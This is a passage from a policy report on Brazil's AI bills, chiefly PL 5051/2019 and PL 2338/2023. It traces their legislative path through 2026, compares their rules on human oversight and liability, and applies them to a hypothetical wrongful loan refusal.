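The delays between versions came from disputes over the main bill. On 18 June two senators asked for more time to study it, and the committee approved another round of hearings. It held three from 1 to 3 July. The speakers included representatives of Google, the banking federation, a trade union confederation and the digital-rights coalition, as well as the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. A vote planned for 9 July did not happen, after Senator Marcos Rogério asked to postpone both it and the discussion.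 The committee held a fourth hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, in September.

Senators also proposed 198 amendments in the committee. The first, from Senator Marcos Pontes in November 2023, was a complete alternative text, and Gomes accepted part of it. The amendments show that senators were negotiating over the main text. By then, a senator who wanted a stricter or looser rule on human oversight could seek it by amending that text and had little reason to defend PL 5051/2019.

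### The votes of December 2024

The committee approved Gomes's report on 5 December 2024. Brasil de Fato describes the vote as symbolic, meaning that individual votes were not counted, and says it followed an agreement among the party groups. The committee's opinion supported the substitute text and repeated that PL 5051/2019 and six other bills should lapse. The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the matter as urgent but postponed voting on it.

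Senators submitted another 45 amendments between then and 10 December, though they withdrew some of them. On that last day, the Senate approved a substitute text for PL 2338/2023. According to its records, this made the seven other bills moot, and they would be archived.

The Senate did not reject PL 5051/2019, as neither the committee nor the full Senate voted against it. Under the Constitution, Congress can take up the subject of a rejected bill again in the same annual session only if an absolute majority of one house proposes it. That restriction does not apply to a bill that lapses because another has passed.

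The Senate did not approve PL 5051/2019, so its provisions can become law through PL 2338/2023 only if that bill contains similar rules. If the Chamber rejected PL 2338/2023, PL 5051/2019 would not be revived, and Valentim or another member of Congress would have to introduce a new bill.

The Senate largely ignored PL 5051/2019 at first. The science committee approved a hearing but never held it. The bill received more consideration after 2022, when the jurists had it in front of them and the later committee held 14 hearings on the subject. Senators debated oversight and liability at length, but mostly in relation to a different text.

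### PL 2338/2023 in the Chamber

PL 2338/2023 is still in the Chamber as of early December 2026, and deputies do not appear to have voted on it. It is before a special committee, a temporary body that examines a particular bill. The committee's rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy who argued in 2019 for restoring the right to human review of automated decisions.

The Chamber came closest to a vote in June 2026. Its president, Hugo Motta, wanted the special committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June he dropped that plan. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber was still working on the text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate before going ahead. *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA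 nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (Correio do Povo) reported that Ribeiro had not finished his report.

Motta's condition makes sense because the Senate will decide on any changes the Chamber makes. An agreement in advance would reduce the risk that senators restore their own version.

Ribeiro also tried to keep the bill from expanding. In mid-June he asked for priority for a separate bill on incentives for data centres but ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*.

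By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Companies still lack a general AI law and cannot be certain what it will require, although the LGPD, the Civil Code and consumer law already apply to AI. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) overstates this gap by calling it a regulatory vacuum. It also notes the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign.

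Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 others attached to it. If deputies approve a text, they could declare those bills moot (*prejudicados*), as the Senate did with PL 5051/2019.

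The elections are over, but little time remains for a vote because this legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but special committees end with the current one. If deputies do not vote on PL 2338/2023 by that date, the next Chamber will have to decide again who examines it.

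## How did its rules compare with those of the three other bills?

The three bills that the Senate joined to PL 5051/2019 are based on many of the same values, but they differ in what they require companies to do and what they allow people to demand.

PL 21/2020, as the Chamber passed it, has ten articles and is the most favourable to business. Its foundations include free enterprise, free competition and self-regulation (Article 4), and public authorities should write specific AI rules only when absolutely necessary (Article 6). PL 872/2021 has six articles and is the closest to Valentim's bill in length and style. Vital do Rêgo (2021), in *Bill of Law No. 872 of 2021*, justified it mainly by economic growth, citing an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035. PL 2338/2023 had 45 articles when Pacheco introduced it, and it sets out detailed rights,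 duties and penalties as well as principles.

| | PL 5051/2019 | PL 21/2020, as passed by the Chamber | PL 872/2021, as introduced | PL 2338/2023, as introduced | PL 2338/2023, as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | Systems that can learn (Art. 2) | None | Systems that infer how to reach objectives (Art. 4) | Similar, and also covers generated content (Art. 4) |
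| Human oversight | AI always auxiliary to human decisions (Art. 4) | No general duty | Human intervention "whenever necessary" (Arts. 2, 4) | Right to human review (Art. 10); oversight of high-risk systems (Art. 20) | Human review and oversight for high-risk systems (Arts. 6, 8) |
| Civil liability | The "supervisor" (Art. 4) | Fault by default; strict for consumer cases and public services (Art. 6) | No rule | Strict for high-risk systems; presumed fault for others (Art. 27) | Consumer Defence Code and Civil Code, with help on proof (Arts. 35–37) |
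| Workers | Protection and training (Arts. 3, 5) | Training (Art. 7) | Training in technology and AI (Art. 5) | Respect for labour rights (Art. 2); hiring systems are high-risk (Art. 17) | A separate section on reducing harm to workers |
| Regulator and penalties | None | Sector regulators (Art. 8); no penalties | None | An AI authority; fines of up to R$50 million per violation (Arts. 32, 36) | A national system of regulators; fines with the same ceiling |

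PL 21/2020's definition of AI excludes automation that only follows pre-programmed parameters and cannot learn. Sarlet, Corrêa and Oliveira (2022), in *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei*, object that this would leave out many industrial robots, some combat drones and Deep Blue, the chess computer. Their submission to the Commission of Jurists came from an AI ethics group and two graduate programmes at PUCRS, a Catholic university in southern Brazil. Article 1 of PL 5051/2019 covers only the *use* of AI, but they wanted the law to cover a system's whole life, including data collection, training and testing, because a fault can enter at any of these stages.

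The later bills also cover copyright, which Valentim's does not mention. PL 21/2020 would let developers train AI on protected works if this did not harm the owner's normal exploitation of them (Article 5). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that PL 2338/2023 would instead require developers to pay rights holders.

### Human oversight

Valentim applied one rule to every AI decision system, and none of the other bills kept it.

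PL 21/2020 has no general requirement of human oversight. An authority that finds a high risk may ask for information about safety measures (Article 6), but a company could still let software decide alone. PL 872/2021 requires AI systems to have tools that allow human intervention when "necessary" (Article 4), but does not explain when that is or who judges it. This requirement is much easier to meet than Valentim's rule, since the software can decide as long as someone is able to step in.

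Sarlet and colleagues noticed that only the two Senate bills mentioned human supervision or intervention, and they thought PL 21/2020 should include it. They recommended the wording of PL 872/2021, which leaves room for systems that work alone, over that of Valentim's bill, which contains the word "always".

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, proposed a different structure. An initial assessment determines a system's level of risk. The bill bans systems of "excessive" risk and puts stricter duties on high-risk ones. It deals with human involvement in several places:

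- A person whose interests a system significantly affects may ask for human intervention or review (Article 10). If that is provably impossible, the operator must offer an effective alternative.
- The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, override them and stop the system (Article 20).
- A person must make the final decision when the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety (Article 11).

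Article 11 is closest to Valentim's rule, but it covers only the most serious decisions. Article 20 gives supervisors what they need to find mistakes, which Valentim's bill did not do even though it required supervision. Article 10 gives the affected person a right, whereas Valentim's Article 4 only regulates how the system operates.

The Senate narrowed the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. Article 6 of the text it passed gives them only to people affected by high-risk systems. Pacheco's original wording based them on how much a system affected the person, whether or not the system was high-risk.

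Senators also had a chance to adopt Valentim's rule directly, through an amendment he filed to PL 872/2021 in May 2021 that reproduced Article 4. Gomes (2024) left it out, explaining in his report to the Temporary Committee on AI that many systems are meant to work without supervision. A digital camera chooses settings that its owner would not know how to choose, and electrical protection systems act faster than a person can react. Gomes supported stronger human oversight and review but would not require every system to be auxiliary in every context.

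His examples show that "always" is too broad, at least on the strict reading of Article 4. They support applying the rule to fewer systems, which is roughly what PL 2338/2023 does. They don't justify rejecting it for decisions about someone's rights, such as a refusal of benefits, because none of them involves such a decision.

The jurists also heard an argument for strong duties before any harm occurs. Picolo, Buarque and colleagues (2022), in *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas*, wrote for LAPIN, a research centre in Brasília. They argued that nobody can yet calculate the risks of AI reliably, and that compensation is of little use after a catastrophe. They therefore favoured the precautionary principle in one of two forms:

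- In a moderate form, the law lists unacceptable risks in advance and requires companies to manage the others.
- In a strong form, developers or users must prove that an activity is safe before they begin it.

PL 2338/2023 resembles the moderate form. PL 21/2020 takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Article 6 directs authorities to consider concrete risks and compare them with the system's benefits and with the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. This comparison is useful because human decision-makers, such as loan officers, also make mistakes. But the bill does not define levels of risk, and Sarlet and colleagues warned that judges would end up defining them.

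A risk-based system has its own weakness, because a person's rights can depend on whether a particular use is on a list. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have stopped the regulator from updating the list, arguing that new uses appear faster than Congress can legislate.

### Liability

Valentim's Bill 5051/2019 made only the supervisor liable. Like other critics, Sarlet and colleagues could not tell who counted as the supervisor, and they asked whether it might even be another AI system. They recommended working from PL 21/2020 instead.

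Article 6 of PL 21/2020 instructs whoever writes liability rules for AI to make fault the default basis for liability, though other laws may depart from this. The rules should consider what each party actually contributed to the damage and whether it made reasonable efforts to follow good practice. The bill keeps strict liability for harm to consumers and for harm caused by public bodies or by private companies that provide public services.

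Sarlet and colleagues accepted that fault-based liability gives companies a reason to test their systems properly, since doing so can protect them from liability. But they objected that a victim may be unable to prove carelessness if the system is opaque or the company protects its workings as a trade secret. They proposed keeping fault-based liability only where neither problem arises. Otherwise, they would apply any special law on the subject or, if there is none, strict liability. Many commercial AI systems are opaque or secret to some degree, so this exception to fault-based liability could easily become the main rule.

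Picolo and colleagues doubted that a simple choice between fault and strict liability suits AI. They also distinguished the developer from whoever puts the system to use, noting that one company can be both. Naming either one would have been clearer than Bill 5051's term, "supervisor".

Pacheco's bill used a similar distinction, between the provider and the operator. Under Article 27, both are strictly liable for damage from systems of high or excessive risk, each according to its part in the damage. For other systems, the bill presumes fault, and the defendant has to disprove it. The victim therefore never has to prove fault, which answers the objection about opacity. But dividing liability by each party's part could bring back the disputes between companies that making a single person liable would avoid.

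The Senate abandoned this regime. Gomes preferred the general rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code, arguing that much AI has long been part of everyday life and that these laws have proved adequate for it. This is convincing for the low-risk systems he mentions elsewhere in his report, such as spelling correctors, antivirus programs and most video games. Courts have less experience with systems that make serious decisions in ways outsiders cannot inspect, so the argument is less convincing for them.

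The text the Senate passed deals with part of this problem. Consumer cases stay under consumer law (Article 35). In other cases, judges are to consider the system's autonomy and level of risk when they decide which kind of liability applies (Article 36). They must also shift the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the way the system works makes proof too difficult (Article 37). This helps victims, but outside consumer law a company may not know before a lawsuit whether it is strictly liable.

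### A loan refused because of wrong data

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan online. Her credit file wrongly includes someone else's unpaid debt, so the bank's system refuses her. Nobody at the bank has looked at the application.

Under the LGPD, she can already have the data corrected and ask the bank to review the decision, although that review may also be automated. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice ruled that consumers may ask which personal data a credit score uses and where the data came from. If a lender wrongly refuses credit because of incorrect data, the lender, the credit bureau and the source of the data can all be strictly liable, and the victim may claim full compensation from any of them. The bills would have changed her position in different ways.

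**PL 5051/2019.** On the strict reading of Article 4, the bank broke the law because no person made the decision. On the looser reading, it may have complied if its staff set the lending criteria and checked samples. Either way, the bill gives her no right to an explanation or a human review. She could claim compensation from the "supervisor", but would first have to establish whether that was the bank, an employee or the company that supplied the software. Suing the bank under existing consumer law would be simpler.

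**PL 21/2020** does not cover the system if it only applies fixed rules and cannot learn. If it does learn, she could ask who operates it and, where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights, what general criteria it uses (Article 5). She could not demand the reasons for her own refusal or a review by a person. The bank would be liable even without fault, but only for its actual part in the damage. It could use that limit to try to shift most of the cost to the credit bureau, and she might then be worse off than under the 2014 ruling.

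Article 4 of PL 872/2021 would require AI systems to produce traceable decisions and allow human intervention when "necessary". A person affected by a decision could argue that her case met this condition, but the bill has no procedure for requesting intervention. It also has no liability rule, so she would have to rely on existing law for compensation.

**PL 2338/2023 as introduced** is the best text for a woman refused credit by a bank's AI system. She could demand an explanation from the bank, contest the refusal, have the data corrected and ask for a human review (Articles 8 to 10). Credit assessment is on the high-risk list (Article 17), so the bank would be strictly liable as the system's operator, and the software's provider might be too. She would still have to show that the refusal caused her damage.

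**PL 2338/2023 as passed by the Senate.** Her right to a human review depends on whether the system is high-risk. In June 2024 Gomes refused to remove credit assessment from the high-risk list because it has significant consequences for the people affected. But the list in the final text (Article 14) does not appear to name it. The nearest item covers access to essential public and private services, and a bank could argue that a personal loan is not essential. If the bank won that argument, her right to a review would come from the LGPD, which lets a machine carry it out. Her claim for compensation would remain under consumer law.

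Consumer law already protects a bank's customer fairly well, so her compensation depends less on the choice of bill than one might expect from the long argument over liability. The bills differ more on whether she can require the bank to have a person review her application. If she still needs the loan, that review would probably help her more than a lawsuit.

A separate bill in the Chamber could give her that right. In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It provides for human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination. Deputies do not appear to have adopted a new version of PL 2338/2023, so that bill's latest rules on oversight and liability are still the Senate's.

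### What can be traced to PL 5051/2019?

Many of Valentim's ideas reappear in the later bills, but most of them also appear in the OECD principles, which are slightly older than his bill. The shared ideas include human well-being, human rights, democratic values, transparency, safety and preparing workers for change. Vital do Rêgo named the OECD and the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement on responsible AI, as his models, and did not mention PL 5051/2019.

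The rules on human oversight are not clear evidence of influence either. The OECD principles call for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", suited to the context and the state of the art. Article 5 of Pacheco's bill includes a right to human determination with almost the same qualification, so the OECD is a more likely source than Valentim. The right to human review also has a closer precedent in the LGPD, which included such a right until 2018.

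PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021 introduce their guidelines for federal, state and municipal government with nearly the same sentence. This does not necessarily mean that one bill copied another, because the sentence comes almost word for word from Article 24 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014.

The rapporteur, Gomes, gave PL 5051/2019 limited credit. He wrote that the principles in his substitute text included those of Valentim's bill, but he credited five other bills in the same sentence and attributed no particular principle to PL 5051/2019. The only proposal on principles that he said he had left out was Valentim's amendment, which required AI always to be auxiliary. He credited the new section on workers to two amendments to PL 872/2021, by Paulo Paim and Rogério Carvalho, even though Valentim had called in 2019 for policies to protect workers.

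The best evidence of direct borrowing is a smaller provision, the guarantee of the gradual adoption of AI, which appears in exactly the same words in Article 5 of both PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The guideline is unusual and is not among the OECD principles, so Vital do Rêgo probably took it from Valentim. Senators Weverton and Rose de Freitas then proposed deleting it from PL 872/2021, and Gomes counted both amendments among those his text accommodated.
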